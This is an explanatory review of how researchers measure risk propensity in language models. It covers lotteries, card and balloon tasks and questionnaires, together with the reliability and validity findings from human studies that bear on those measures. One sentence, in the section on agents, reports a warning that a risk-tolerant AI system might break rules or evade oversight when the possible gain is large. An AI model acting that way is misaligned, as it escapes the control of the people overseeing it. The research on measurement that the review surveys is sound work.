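# How reliable are behavioral-task measures of risk propensity in language models

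## Risk propensity and how a measure of it is judged

Risk propensity is how readily an agent accepts uncertain outcomes in place of safer ones. Economists and psychologists, who also call it risk preference or risk attitude, usually measure it in people in one of two ways. In a behavioral task, researchers infer it from choices, such as which lottery someone picks or how many cards they turn over before stopping. In a self-report, people answer a questionnaire about their willingness to take risks. Researchers now give both kinds of test to large language models.

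A developer who scores a model on lottery questions may learn very little about how it will act when it advises a customer on a pension or manages a budget by itself. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, gave lotteries and questionnaires to 54 models from six companies and compared the scores with the advice the same models gave on dilemmas written by real people. Among the 29 models whose answers were competent and coherent enough to score, the questionnaires predicted how risky the advice was, but the lotteries did not. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, a test suite built around lottery-type choices, list as a limitation that a model's answers to lotteries may not predict its behavior when it acts as an agent.

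### Propensity and capability

Most tests of AI systems measure capabilities, but a risk score measures a propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. The paper supplies test items for 28 propensities, including risk aversion, altruism, conscientiousness and the habit of answering confidently without knowing.

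The difference changes the mathematics of the score. More capability helps, or at least doesn't hurt. With a propensity, both too much and too little can cause failure. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from the usual model in educational testing, in which the probability of success on a question rises steadily with ability:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

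Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. For a propensity they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the propensity, b₁ and b₂ are the lower and upper edges of an "ideal band", and A scales the peak to 1. The paper's example for risk aversion is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which pay $10, $15 and $5 on average. A reckless agent picks the $500 gamble and an over-cautious one picks the certain $10, so the agents in between earn the most on average.

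That example has a right answer because it defines success as the highest average payoff. Many decisions have no such standard, and the right amount of risk then depends on whose decision it is. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two diners, Nate and Kate, choosing between a popular restaurant that takes no reservations and a mediocre one that does. Both value the popular restaurant more than twice as highly, and both put the chance of getting in at about 50%. Nate tries the popular restaurant and Kate books the mediocre one, and neither is making a mistake. An AI assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds could not choose correctly for both of them, because it would also need to know their attitudes to risk.

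Risk propensity matters in agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, mainly because an agent's own attitude to risk directly affects what it does. With a chatbot, a person decides whether to act on the advice. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to decide what an agent's attitude should be. In their view, an agent that is a proxy for its user should copy the user's attitude. If it is more like an off-the-shelf tool, the developer should set the attitude, or at least limit it. Both approaches require someone to measure it. Mikaelson and colleagues also warn that a risk-tolerant system might break rules or evade oversight when the possible gain is large enough.

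### One gamble, three attitudes

Mikaelson and colleagues offered models a choice between a gamble that pays 20 tokens with 50% probability and otherwise nothing, and sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens. The gamble's expected value, the average payoff with each outcome weighted by its probability, is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 tokens.

A risk-neutral agent takes the gamble when the sure amount is below 10, takes the sure amount when it is above 10, and is indifferent at 10. A risk-averse agent will give up some expected value for certainty, so it might already accept a sure 8. A risk-seeking agent might turn down a sure 12. The sure amount at which an agent is indifferent is its certainty equivalent for that gamble. Subtracting the expected value gives the risk premium, which researchers usually state as a share of the expected value. A certainty equivalent of 8 gives (8 − 10)/10, or −20%, and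 one of 12 gives +20%. Negative means risk-averse. (Economists often define the premium with the opposite sign, so it pays to check.)

Expected value leaves out a lot that people care about. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare a coin flip that wins 10 or loses 1 with a coin flip that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both have an expected value of 4.5, so a risk-neutral agent is indifferent between them, but almost everyone else would prefer one to the other.

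An agent could choose the sure 8 for reasons other than a dislike of uncertainty. For example, each extra token may be worth less to it than the last. Suppose the value of an amount grows with its square root. The gamble is then worth half of √20, or about 2.24, which is also the value of a sure 5 tokens (√5). This agent would accept any sure amount above 5, for a risk premium of −50%, even though it is only maximizing average value. Expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under uncertainty, doesn't separate the two explanations. Blais and Weber (2006), in *A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations*, point out that "risk attitude" in that framework is only a label for how the value function curves. Mikaelson and colleagues regard the two as conceptually distinct but say they did not try to separate them. They argue that the problem is smaller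 when a model switches at the expected value itself, because that pattern is strong evidence of risk neutrality unless the good becomes more valuable the more of it one has.

An agent can also appear risk-averse because it misjudges the odds. If it treats a 50% chance as 40%, it will value the gamble at 8 tokens and look 20% risk-averse, even if it has no aversion to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that in people it is hard to tell a deliberate weighting of probabilities from an error in reasoning about them.

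### Four instruments

A choice ladder, or multiple price list, uses the gamble above to estimate a subject's certainty equivalent. The subject makes a series of choices between the gamble, which stays fixed, and a sure amount that rises from 0 in steps of 1. A consistent subject takes the gamble at first and switches once to the sure amount, and the switch point brackets the certainty equivalent. For example, someone who takes the gamble over 7 but prefers a sure 8 has a certainty equivalent between 7 and 8. People usually see the whole ladder at once, but a researcher can also give a model each choice as a separate question.

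In the Columbia Card Task, a player faces 32 face-down cards and knows how many are loss cards, how much each gain card adds to the score and how much a loss card subtracts (Kapadia, Tang and John, 2026, *Jokers in the deck*). Turning over a loss card ends the round. With three loss cards, the chance of turning one over is 3 in 32 (about 9%) on the first card and 3 in 22 (about 14%) after ten safe cards. The number of cards the player is willing to turn over measures risk-taking. In the "hot" version, the player turns over cards one at a time and sees each result. In the "cold" version, the player names a number in advance. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) chose the cold version for language models in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*.

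In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, the subject inflates a balloon on a screen. PhenX Toolkit's *Laboratory Test of Risk Taking (Balloon Analogue Risk Task)* describes the standard protocol, in which each pump adds five cents to a temporary account. The subject can bank the money at any time, but loses whatever that balloon has earned if it bursts. There are 30 balloons, and the score is the average number of pumps on those that did not burst. Burst balloons are excluded because they understate how far the subject meant to go. Unlike the card task, this task does not state the odds, so a low score could reflect a dislike of unknown odds as much as a dislike of risk.

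The Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale (DOSPERT) is a self-report questionnaire. Blais and Weber's revised version lists 30 activities and asks respondents how likely they would be to do each one, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely). The activities fall into five domains: ethical, financial, health and safety, social, and recreational. They include having an affair with a married person, putting 10% of one's annual income into a new business, and taking a weekend skydiving class. The scale separates the domains because people who take risks in one part of life often avoid them in another. Blais and Weber also distinguish a person's perception of how risky an activity is from their attitude toward risk, since two people may give different answers about skydiving only because one of them thinks it is more dangerous. Fish et al. and Kocielnik et al. both gave models the 30-item,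 7-point version. An earlier study, *Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models* (2024), used 50 items and a 5-point scale, so a raw DOSPERT score is hard to interpret unless the version is known.

### Reliability

Test-retest reliability is the degree to which a test gives the same scores when it is repeated. People retake the test weeks or years later, whereas a model is usually given the same prompt many times, because its output is partly random and its answer can change between runs. Parallel-forms reliability is the degree to which differently worded or formatted versions of a test give the same scores. Mikaelson and colleagues, for instance, compared "50% chance of 20 Tokens" with a version in which the tokens arrive 5 times in 10. A developer needs both checks, because a model could in principle give the same answer on fifty runs and still change it when the two options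 swap places.

The usual summary is a reliability coefficient, which Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, write in its simplest form as:

reliability = between-subject variance / (between-subject variance + error variance)

Between-subject variance is how much the subjects, whether people or models, really differ from one another. Error variance is the noise in each subject's score. If the first is 4 and the second is 1, reliability is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. If more similar subjects take the same test, with the same error variance but a between-subject variance of only 1, reliability drops to 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5.

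Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) based their argument in *The reliability paradox* on this property. Experimenters call an effect reliable when nearly everyone shows it every time, while researchers who study individual differences call a measure reliable when it ranks individuals consistently, which requires them to differ. A task that is more reliable in the first sense can therefore be less reliable in the second.

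Repeatability and reliability are easy to confuse with language models. A model's score is repeatable if its certainty equivalent barely changes from run to run, but a reliability coefficient can't be calculated from one model because it requires a group of models to compare. If every model gave the same answer on every run of a test, the test would have no measurement error, but it couldn't distinguish a cautious model from a bold one.

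### Validity

A task can produce repeatable scores and still measure the wrong attribute. Convergent validity is agreement between different measures meant to capture the same attribute. If the card task and the balloon task both measure risk propensity, models that turn over more cards should also pump the balloon more.

Noise hides some of that agreement. Karvelis and Diaconescu give the standard formula for how much:

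observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

If two measures have a true correlation of 0.5 and reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, their observed correlation will be about 0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or 0.32. Shared variance is the square of the correlation, so it will appear to be 10% when it is really 25%.

Even two measures of exactly the same thing cannot be expected to correlate more strongly than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, estimated average reliabilities in people of 0.25 for behavioral risk tasks and 0.61 for self-reported propensity, which would cap the correlation between a typical task and a typical questionnaire at about 0.39.

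A weak correlation between two risk tests might mean that they measure different things, or only that one of them is noisy. With language models, a researcher can help settle the question by running the same prompt hundreds of times and averaging the results, which removes most of the run-to-run noise. If the correlation stays near zero after that, and the models do differ on both tests, run-to-run noise is no longer a good explanation. The formula that corrects a correlation for noise assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If two questionnaires both pick up a habit of choosing high numbers, their scores will correlate because of the habit, and the correction will exaggerate how much they have in common.

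Predictive validity is whether a score predicts behavior outside the test. The developer wanted to know this at the start, and Fish and colleagues used their dilemmas to test one version of it.

Construct validity, the broadest of these ideas, is whether a score reflects the attribute it is named after. No single coefficient can establish it, so researchers argue for it from a pattern of results. Lejuez and colleagues presented the balloon task in *Evaluation of a behavioral measure of risk taking* (2002) and found that people who pumped more also scored higher on sensation seeking and impulsivity, and reported more addictive, unhealthy and unsafe behavior. This evidence from people does not automatically apply to models. Fish and colleagues found that models often treated small-stakes lotteries as math problems and gave the answer with the highest expected value. Even if such a model scored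 the same on every run and on every other small-stakes lottery, the developer would still not know how it treats risk when there is nothing to calculate.

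## What studies of people found about risk tasks

Researchers designed the lottery, card and balloon tasks for people, and most of the evidence on how well the tasks work comes from studies of people. These studies found that people's scores change more over time than their questionnaire answers do, and that a person who takes many risks on one task often takes few on another. Some of this inconsistency is noise, which researchers can reduce or correct for, but correcting for it helps much only when the tasks are very similar.

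### Thirty-nine measures in one day

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues gave 39 measures of risk-taking to 1,507 healthy adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin (*Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, 2017). Most earlier studies had used only one or a few measures, so it was hard to tell whether a result came from the people or from the test.

Twenty-two of the measures were self-reports of propensity, including an earlier version of DOSPERT, a single question about willingness to take risks in general, and scales for sensation seeking and impulsivity. Another eight were frequency measures, which are also self-reports but cover particular acts, such as how much someone smokes, drinks or gambles, rather than attitudes. The remaining nine came from eight behavioral tasks, among them the balloon task, the card task, a multiple price list and several sets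 of lotteries. Seven of the eight tasks involved real money. Each participant started with a bonus of 15 Swiss francs or 10 euros and could double it or lose it all, depending on the result of one randomly drawn task.

After removing the effects of age, sex and study site, Frey and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.20 between two propensity measures, 0.18 between two frequency measures and only 0.08 between two task measures. The propensity correlation is modest partly because the questionnaires deliberately cover different areas of life. Between different kinds of measure, the average correlation was 0.13 for propensity and frequency measures, 0.06 for tasks and propensity measures, and 0.03 for tasks and frequency measures. Two measures with a correlation of 0.06 share less than half a percent of their variance.

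The researchers also ranked all 1,507 people on each measure, from most to least risk-taking, and averaged each person's ranks. These averages would spread evenly from 1 to 1,507 if the measures agreed perfectly, and bunch in the middle if the measures were unrelated. For the tasks, they bunched almost as tightly as random ranks would. This check is useful because it doesn't assume a linear relationship between the measures.

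Six months later, 109 of the Berlin participants took the whole battery again. The average correlation between first and second scores was 0.68 for propensity measures, 0.65 for frequency measures and 0.46 for tasks. The task figure is uncertain because so few people were retested (the 95% interval runs from 0.29 to 0.63), but people were clearly much more consistent when repeating the same task than across different tasks, where the correlation was 0.08.

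### A general factor that leaves out the tasks

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and intelligence researchers summarize this with a general factor called g. Frey and colleagues looked for a similar factor, R, in risk-taking. They fitted a bifactor model, which divides the variance of each measure into three parts: a part shared with measures across the whole battery (R), a part shared only with a smaller group of measures (such as those about health or recreation), and a part the model doesn't explain.

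The model explained 31% of the total variance in the measures, and R accounted for 61% of that, or about 19% of the total. R was very stable, though, with a correlation of 0.85 over six months.

R explained a substantial part of the variation in several propensity and frequency measures, but little or none in the tasks. DOSPERT's health questions correlated with R at 0.79, and the single question about risk-taking in general correlated with it at 0.57. When the researchers applied a stricter rule for keeping measures in the model, 13 of the 39 remained, none of which was a task.

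Any general factor was likely to lean toward what self-reports have in common, because 30 of the 39 measures were self-reports. But the model also allowed the tasks to form a group of their own, and they mostly did not. The only smaller factor that drew on several tasks covered choices among lotteries. Combining the lotteries did not make the scores much more stable over time, and people with better numerical skills scored slightly higher on the factor, which suggests that it partly reflects arithmetic skill. R therefore does not justify a composite index of tasks, because the tasks do not share that factor.

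### Different tasks, different strategies

*The risk elicitation puzzle* (Pedroni, Frey and colleagues, 2017) examined six of the behavioral methods more closely. It used the same 1,507 people, so it is a second analysis of one study and not an independent confirmation. A person's apparent risk preference on an absolute scale and their rank among the participants both changed from method to method.

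Pedroni and colleagues tested whether those differences came from the different payoffs and odds that the methods use. Someone with one consistent attitude might choose cautiously in one set of gambles and boldly in another. The researchers fitted cumulative prospect theory, a model of choice with separate parameters for how a person values gains and losses and how they weight probabilities. If one attitude lay behind all the choices, the fitted parameters should have agreed across methods even where the raw scores did not, but they disagreed too. Mata, Frey and colleagues (2018) add in *Risk Preference* that describing people's choices with such parameters did not raise the correlations between tasks.

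Pedroni and colleagues attribute part of the inconsistency to participants changing their decision strategy between methods. Behavior differed markedly depending on, for example, whether a task presented its risks as a game or in abstract form, according to *Risk Preference is a Relatively Stable Personality Trait* (2017), a Max Planck Institute for Human Development press release on both papers. The researchers suggest that people may partly construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever the task makes prominent. If so, there may be no single quantity that all the tasks measure.

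Risk tasks can also measure abilities. In some tasks, a risky option looks attractive but loses money in the long run, and players have to learn this from experience. A slow learner keeps picking the bad option and gets the same score as someone who enjoys the risk. Mata and colleagues report that older adults appear more risk-seeking than younger ones on these tasks. In a separate sample of 951 Germans aged 18 to 80, self-reports showed the usual pattern of more risk-taking among men and younger adults, but behavioral tasks did not.

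Another possible explanation is that the payments were too small for participants to care about. Frey and colleagues paid typical laboratory amounts, so if this is right, it is a problem for most of the literature, not only their study. They also point out that questionnaires gave fairly consistent results with no money at stake.

### The same pattern in 33 panels

One laboratory study of young adults in two cities could be unrepresentative. Bagaïni and colleagues pooled data from 33 panels, which are surveys of the same people repeated over the years. The data cover 57 samples, 579,114 respondents and 358 measures of risk preference. The repeated measurements allowed the researchers to fit a model that separates random error from real change in people over time. The reliability figures below exclude real change, whereas the six-month figures from Basel and Berlin include it.

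| Kind of measure | Average correlation within the kind, Frey and colleagues | Average correlation within the kind, Bagaïni and colleagues | Six-month retest, Frey and colleagues | Estimated reliability, Bagaïni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported propensity | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Frequency of risky activities | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Behavioral tasks | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.25 |

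Tasks rank last in every column, and average correlations between different kinds of measure were again about 0.1 or lower. The tasks in the panels correlated more strongly with one another than the laboratory tasks did, probably because they are more alike. Nearly all of them concern investment, gambling or insurance, while the laboratory battery also included balloons, cards and a driving test. There is also much less evidence on tasks than the total suggests. Few panels have time to run them, so only 1,674 of the 74,264 retest correlations came from tasks.

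The reliability of self-reports also varied a lot. Among frequency measures, it ranged from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical risks, which is below the average task. Tasks varied less, from 0.21 for insurance to 0.33 for investment, so no task in these domains was as stable as the typical questionnaire.

The gap also shows over longer periods. Rui Mata, a psychologist at Basel, and colleagues combined published retests and found that after five years the correlation was about 0.2 for lottery choices and about 0.5 for self-reports. Major personality traits have correlations of about 0.6 over ten years. Mata also co-wrote both studies in the table, but Dutch and Australian groups have since found weak agreement as well.

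### The reliability paradox

One possible reason for the tasks' low reliability is the paradox that Hedge and colleagues describe. A task designed to produce the same effect in everyone leaves few differences by which to rank people.

In the Stroop task, a test of attention and self-control, people name the color in which a word appears, and they are slower when the word names a different color. This effect appeared in every attempt in a large replication project. Hedge and colleagues had students do seven such tasks twice, three weeks apart. The reliabilities of the tasks' main effects ranged from 0 to 0.82, and most were too low for studying individual differences. An impulsivity questionnaire that the same students filled in had reliabilities between 0.70 and 0.91.

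The flanker task, in which people report the direction of an arrow while ignoring the arrows around it, shows how this happens. In the first group of students, reaction times were fairly reliable both when the surrounding arrows pointed the same way (0.74) and when they pointed the other way (0.66). The task measures the difference between these two times, which had a reliability of only 0.40. Slow people are slow in both conditions, so subtracting one time from the other removes much of the real variation between people but leaves the noise from both measurements.

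It isn't clear how much of this applies to risk tasks. The balloon task's score is an average number of pumps and a lottery score is usually a count of risky choices, so neither involves a subtraction. Scores on the tasks in Basel and Berlin also varied about as much between people, relative to their average, as scores on the propensity questionnaires did (0.30 against 0.32). But noise adds to the spread just as real differences do, so these figures don't show whether people really differed as much on the tasks. Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that laboratory tasks may be so tightly structured that people's own tendencies have little effect on their choices, which is close to the paradox.

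If the reliability paradox explains the low reliability, better task design could fix it. In five experiments, *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* modified attention tasks of the same family to make people process the conflicting information, and two of the new versions gave reliable individual scores in under 100 trials. This is good evidence that low reliability is a problem with particular versions of a task rather than with behavioral testing in general, but it does not show that scores from two reliable tasks would agree.

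### What correcting for noise repairs

Economists who defend risk tasks usually first point to measurement error, which is large. *How serious is the measurement error problem in risk aversion tasks* analyzed 16 datasets from four common risk tasks and found that noise made up about half of the variance in scores, even when people repeated a task within one session.

Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, developed a way to remove its effect when a researcher has two measurements of the same attribute. Suppose that x is a person's true attitude and that the two scores are x₁ = x + e₁ and x₂ = x + e₂, where the errors are unrelated to each other and to everything else. A researcher who wants to know how some outcome y depends on the attitude would normally regress y on x₁, which gives

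cov(x₁, y) / var(x₁) = cov(x, y) / (var(x) + var(e₁))

The error variance in the denominator makes the result too small. But the two scores have only x in common, so their covariance equals var(x), without any error. Using the second score as a stand-in, or "instrument", for the first gives

cov(x₂, y) / cov(x₂, x₁) = cov(x, y) / var(x)

which is the true slope. The full method also swaps the roles of the two scores and combines the results, and it extends to cases where y is another noisy test.

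In *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods*, Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023) gave 4,282 Dutch adults four risk tasks. Three were multiple price lists, one using a choice ladder and two comparing pairs of gambles. In the fourth, participants divided €75 between a certain payment and a later one that might not arrive. They also rated their willingness to take risks, from 0 to 10, in general and in their finances, career and health.

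| Pair of measures | Raw correlation | Corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|
| Two types of price list | 0.29 to 0.45 | 0.60 to 0.88 |
| Price list and payment-division task | 0.20 to 0.22 | 0.30 to 0.39 |
| Two self-report questions | 0.35 to 0.62 | 0.53 to 0.94 |
| Task and self-report question | 0.07 to 0.26 | 0.11 to 0.39 |

The correction roughly doubles the agreement between price lists, enough to suggest that they measure much the same thing. It increases the agreement between a price list and a task with a different design far less, and tasks and questions remain only weakly related. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv had found a similar improvement among 819 students, with correlations between three tasks and a general risk question rising from a range of 0.13–0.47 to 0.19–0.71.

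The panel data fit this pattern. Dividing the average correlation between tasks (0.20) by their average reliability (0.25) gives a corrected correlation of 0.8. The same calculation for tasks and propensity questionnaires, with an observed correlation of 0.1, gives only about 0.26. Both figures are rough because they combine averages over different sets of measures. Bagaïni and colleagues doubt that noise is the main problem, because differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how strongly measures correlated. But their test pooled all kinds of measures, and the tasks were so uniformly unreliable that it may reveal little about tasks in particular.

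In Basel and Berlin, where the tasks were more varied, the correction helped less. Frey and colleagues adjusted all their correlations for reliability, which raised them, but the gap between tasks and self-reports remained. Some tasks had such low reliability that dividing by it produced implausibly large values, so the researchers chose not to build a factor model on the corrected correlations. This is a general problem with the method, because when a score is mostly noise, a small error in estimating its reliability causes a large error in the corrected correlation.

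Hierarchical models also account for noise. They estimate each person's tendency and the spread of tendencies in the group together, and treat trial-to-trial variation as a separate quantity. A person with erratic answers gets an estimate closer to the group average, and trial noise does not shrink the correlations computed inside the model. Like the correction, these models can recover agreement between tasks that noise has hidden, and they often waste less data. But when a person's tendencies really differ between tasks, as when someone always pumps balloons boldly and picks lotteries cautiously, better estimates only make the difference clearer.

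### What more trials repair

The most direct way to make a noisy test more reliable is to lengthen it. Zhu, Shou and Smithson (2025) tried this with three measures of attitudes to uncertainty in *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*. Their questions leave the odds unclear, unlike questions about plain risk. In the ambiguous version, two forecasters give the same range for the chance of winning, while in the conflicting version each gives a precise figure but the figures differ.

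In the first measure, participants chose between an ambiguous and a conflicting gamble. The researchers searched for each gamble's certainty equivalent in the second measure and its matching probability in the third. The matching probability is the exact chance of winning that a person finds as good as the unclear one. The researchers first asked each question once, and 268 people came back nine days later. In a new experiment, each participant answered seven versions of each question, and the researchers averaged the answers. Of these participants, 226 came back after nine days. Some had answered questions about gambles and the others about medical treatments.

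The usual formula for the reliability of an average, named after Spearman and Brown, says what to expect. If one answer has reliability r and the errors in different answers are independent, the average of k answers has reliability

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

For the matching probability, a single answer had a retest correlation of 0.20–0.24, so the formula predicts about 0.64–0.69 for seven answers. Zhu and colleagues observed 0.50–0.61, a large improvement but less than predicted. The correlation for certainty equivalents rose from 0.50–0.56 to 0.61–0.75, compared with a prediction of almost 0.9. The correlation for the simple choice hardly improved, rising from 0.26 to 0.31–0.33, compared with a prediction of about 0.71.

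The two experiments had different participants and the seven questions varied the range of probabilities, so an exact match is not expected. The shortfall is still informative because people's seven certainty equivalents and seven matching probabilities were consistent with one another within a session, yet the averages shifted over nine days. Some of what looks like random error must therefore come from the day rather than the individual question, and asking more questions on the same day will not remove it. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* makes a similar point about tests of thinking and memory, where reliability rises with the number of trials but a stable trait-like score may need more than one session.

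Averaging also improved agreement between certainty equivalents and matching probabilities. Their correlations rose from 0.05–0.17 in the single-question experiment with the retest to 0.36–0.67. These two measures use almost the same procedure, a search for the point of indifference. The simple choice, which uses a different procedure, still correlated with them at only 0.09–0.36.

### Whether questionnaires agree because they share a format

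If tasks agree best when they look alike, questionnaires might too. Psychologists call this shared-method variance. It can arise when people habitually choose high numbers, or when someone who wrongly thinks of themselves as a daredevil says so on every form. Correcting for noise removes neither effect, so the corrected correlation of 0.94 between two of the Dutch self-report questions could partly reflect a habit of choosing high numbers.

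Task format clearly matters. Bokern and colleagues cite a British survey in which two price lists with different stakes correlated at 0.67, while different types of task correlated at only 0.12 to 0.19. For questionnaires, Frey and colleagues consider a narrower version of the objection, that participants answered them all in one block and may have carried a mood or a way of answering from one to the next. They reply that the tasks were also grouped together but their results didn't agree, and that a passing influence could not explain stability over six months. The second point doesn't rule out a lasting habit of answering in a certain way.

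The low correlations between propensity and frequency measures are better evidence. Both are self-reports, yet they correlated at only about 0.1 in the panels, so describing oneself does not by itself produce much agreement. This doesn't rule out an effect of rating scales, which propensity measures nearly always use and many frequency measures do not. Reports from other people avoid the problem of self-image more directly. In a meta-analysis of impulsivity that Frey and colleagues cite, descriptions by people who knew the subject correlated at about 0.5 with self-reports and about 0.1 with behavioral tasks.

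Bokern and colleagues linked their participants to Dutch register data on savings, investments, debt and self-employment, which share no format with either the tasks or the self-report questions. They also added two survey questions on hand-washing and social distancing during the pandemic. Each self-report question was significantly associated with at least six of the seven outcomes. No task was significantly associated with more than three, and the associations tended to be small. After correction for noise, people one standard deviation more willing to take financial risks were 11 percentage points more likely to own investments, compared with a base rate of 30%. The correction made the estimated effects larger but rarely made an insignificant result significant, so noise does not explain why the tasks were associated with so few outcomes.

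Other surveys have found weaker support for questionnaires. Bokern and colleagues describe a British survey in which no task or question correlated significantly with more than two of eight reported behaviors, a Thai survey in which none did so with more than three of eleven, and an earlier Dutch survey in which none did so with any of six. These surveys had between 661 and 1,122 participants and did not correct for noise, which may partly explain why they found so few significant correlations.

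The Dutch register data also describe people's circumstances in January 2020, before the survey in May and June. People who already owned shares or ran a business may have called themselves willing to take risks because of that. Frey and colleagues think people answer such questions by recalling episodes from their own lives, which would make a questionnaire a rough summary of past behavior. That could explain why questionnaires track real behavior better than short games do, but the explanation only applies to respondents who have past experiences to recall.

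## Running a risk task on a model and scoring it

A language model has no history of smoking or share trading to recall, but it is easier to test repeatedly than a person. A researcher can ask it the same question hundreds of times, each time in a new conversation, so that no answer influences the next. Mikaelson and colleagues did this with the choice between a sure amount and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. They made a series of small decisions to turn the answers into a risk score, and several of these affect the result.

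### From a gamble to a risk premium

The first step is to word the gamble. Mikaelson and colleagues tell the model that it is playing a choice game, must pick one option, and should work out which is better for it before answering. They use tokens instead of dollars because tokens have no value outside the game, so the model has fewer human attitudes to money to imitate. The standard wording also doesn't tell the model to collect as many tokens as possible. With that instruction, the choice would have a right answer, and the test would measure whether the model can find it.

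The ladder has eleven sure amounts, from 5 to 15 in steps of 1. The model receives each choice separately, with no information about the others, so it can't use the middle of the list as a guide. The gamble pays 0 or 20, but the ladder only covers 5 to 15, so it can't measure a premium much beyond 50% in either direction.

Researchers usually ask the model to answer with a single letter, A or B, which is easy to score. Mikaelson and colleagues also tried free-form answers and JSON, a structured format that software can read.

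Researchers also present each choice in both orders, with the sure amount first in half the runs and the gamble first in the rest. If the sure amount always came first, a model that always picks the first option would look extremely cautious. With both orders, that model takes the sure amount half the time on every rung, so it has no switching point, and the researchers can see that something is wrong.

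The model makes each choice 50 times, giving 550 answers for one version of the prompt. If a model's true rate of choosing the sure amount is 50%, the standard error of the observed rate is about 7 percentage points with 50 runs and 16 with 10.

The researchers then fit an S-shaped curve to the answers:

P(sure) = σ(β₀ + β₁x)

Here x is the sure amount, and β₀ and β₁ set the position and steepness of the curve. The certainty equivalent is −β₀/β₁, the amount at which the curve crosses 50%.

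A hypothetical model never accepts a sure amount of 7 or less, accepts 8 in 20% of runs and 9 in 70%, and always accepts 10 or more. The 50% acceptance point is three-fifths of the way from 8 to 9, so the certainty equivalent is about 8.6. A fitted curve gives the same figure. The risk premium is (8.6 − 10)/10, or −14%.

A model that always maximized expected value would score about 9.5 on this ladder, not 10, if it took the sure amount whenever the two options were worth the same. It would never take a sure 9 over the gamble, but it would always take a sure 10, which equals the gamble's expected value, or a sure 11. The curve would rise from 0% at 9 to 100% at 10, crossing 50% halfway between them. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore treat 9.49 as perfect risk neutrality, even though the formula converts it to a premium of about −5%.

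If the same model broke ties in favor of the gamble, it would score 10.5. How a model breaks ties has nothing to do with risk, but it can move the score by a whole token, or 10% of the expected value. Llama 4 Maverick scored 10.44 when it played for itself, which looks like a slight taste for risk but is also close to what an expected-value maximizer would score if it took the gamble in a tie. The invented model is 14% below the expected value but only about 9% below an expected-value maximizer that takes the sure amount in a tie. A ladder with rungs at 9.5 and 10.5, and none at 10, would avoid the problem.

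Stating the premium as a share of expected value works well for gambles of the same shape. It misleads when the shapes differ, because a gamble that pays either 8.5 or 11.5 can never produce a premium beyond 15%. To compare gambles of different shapes, Mikaelson and colleagues use the position of the certainty equivalent between the worst and best payoffs:

u = (certainty equivalent − worst payoff) / (best payoff − worst payoff)

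A score of 0.5 indicates risk neutrality, and lower scores indicate risk aversion. The invented model scores 8.6/20, or 0.43. This scoring method only works for gambles with two equally likely outcomes.

Another approach is to skip the ladder and fit a utility function, which describes how much each payoff is worth to the model. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave six small open models randomly generated pairs of lotteries and fitted many kinds of function to each model's choices. The best one predicted 94% of new choices for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but only 60% for a small DeepSeek reasoning model, compared with about 50% for random guessing. A function that barely beats guessing is weak evidence of a model's attitude to risk, so Wang and colleagues advise checking the fit before interpreting the function. Mikaelson and colleagues decided against this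 method because they found no good evidence that models have a single stable utility function.

### Cards and balloons in words

Card and balloon tasks need more adaptation because people play them on a screen, one move at a time. A text version can still present the moves one at a time. The materials for *Centaur* (2024), a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, include a text version of the Columbia Card Task in which the player presses one key to turn over a card and another to stop.

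In a game with many moves, the model needs a record of what has happened so far. *CogBench* (2024), a set of psychology experiments adapted for language models, lists all earlier choices and payoffs in every new prompt of its slot-machine games. The researchers cut one game from 400 trials to about 80 because some models at the time could not process a longer prompt.

Kocielnik and colleagues avoid this by using the cold version of the card task, in which the model names a number of cards in advance, from 0 to 32. In their balloon task, the model is told the reward per pump and that the balloon will burst at some unknown point, and it also names a number of pumps in advance. In a version for people, participants also name the number beforehand, but the balloon is then inflated. In the text version, the model never sees a balloon burst, so its score can't reflect learning from experience.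 The change also makes the two tasks more alike, and that similarity alone could raise the agreement between them.

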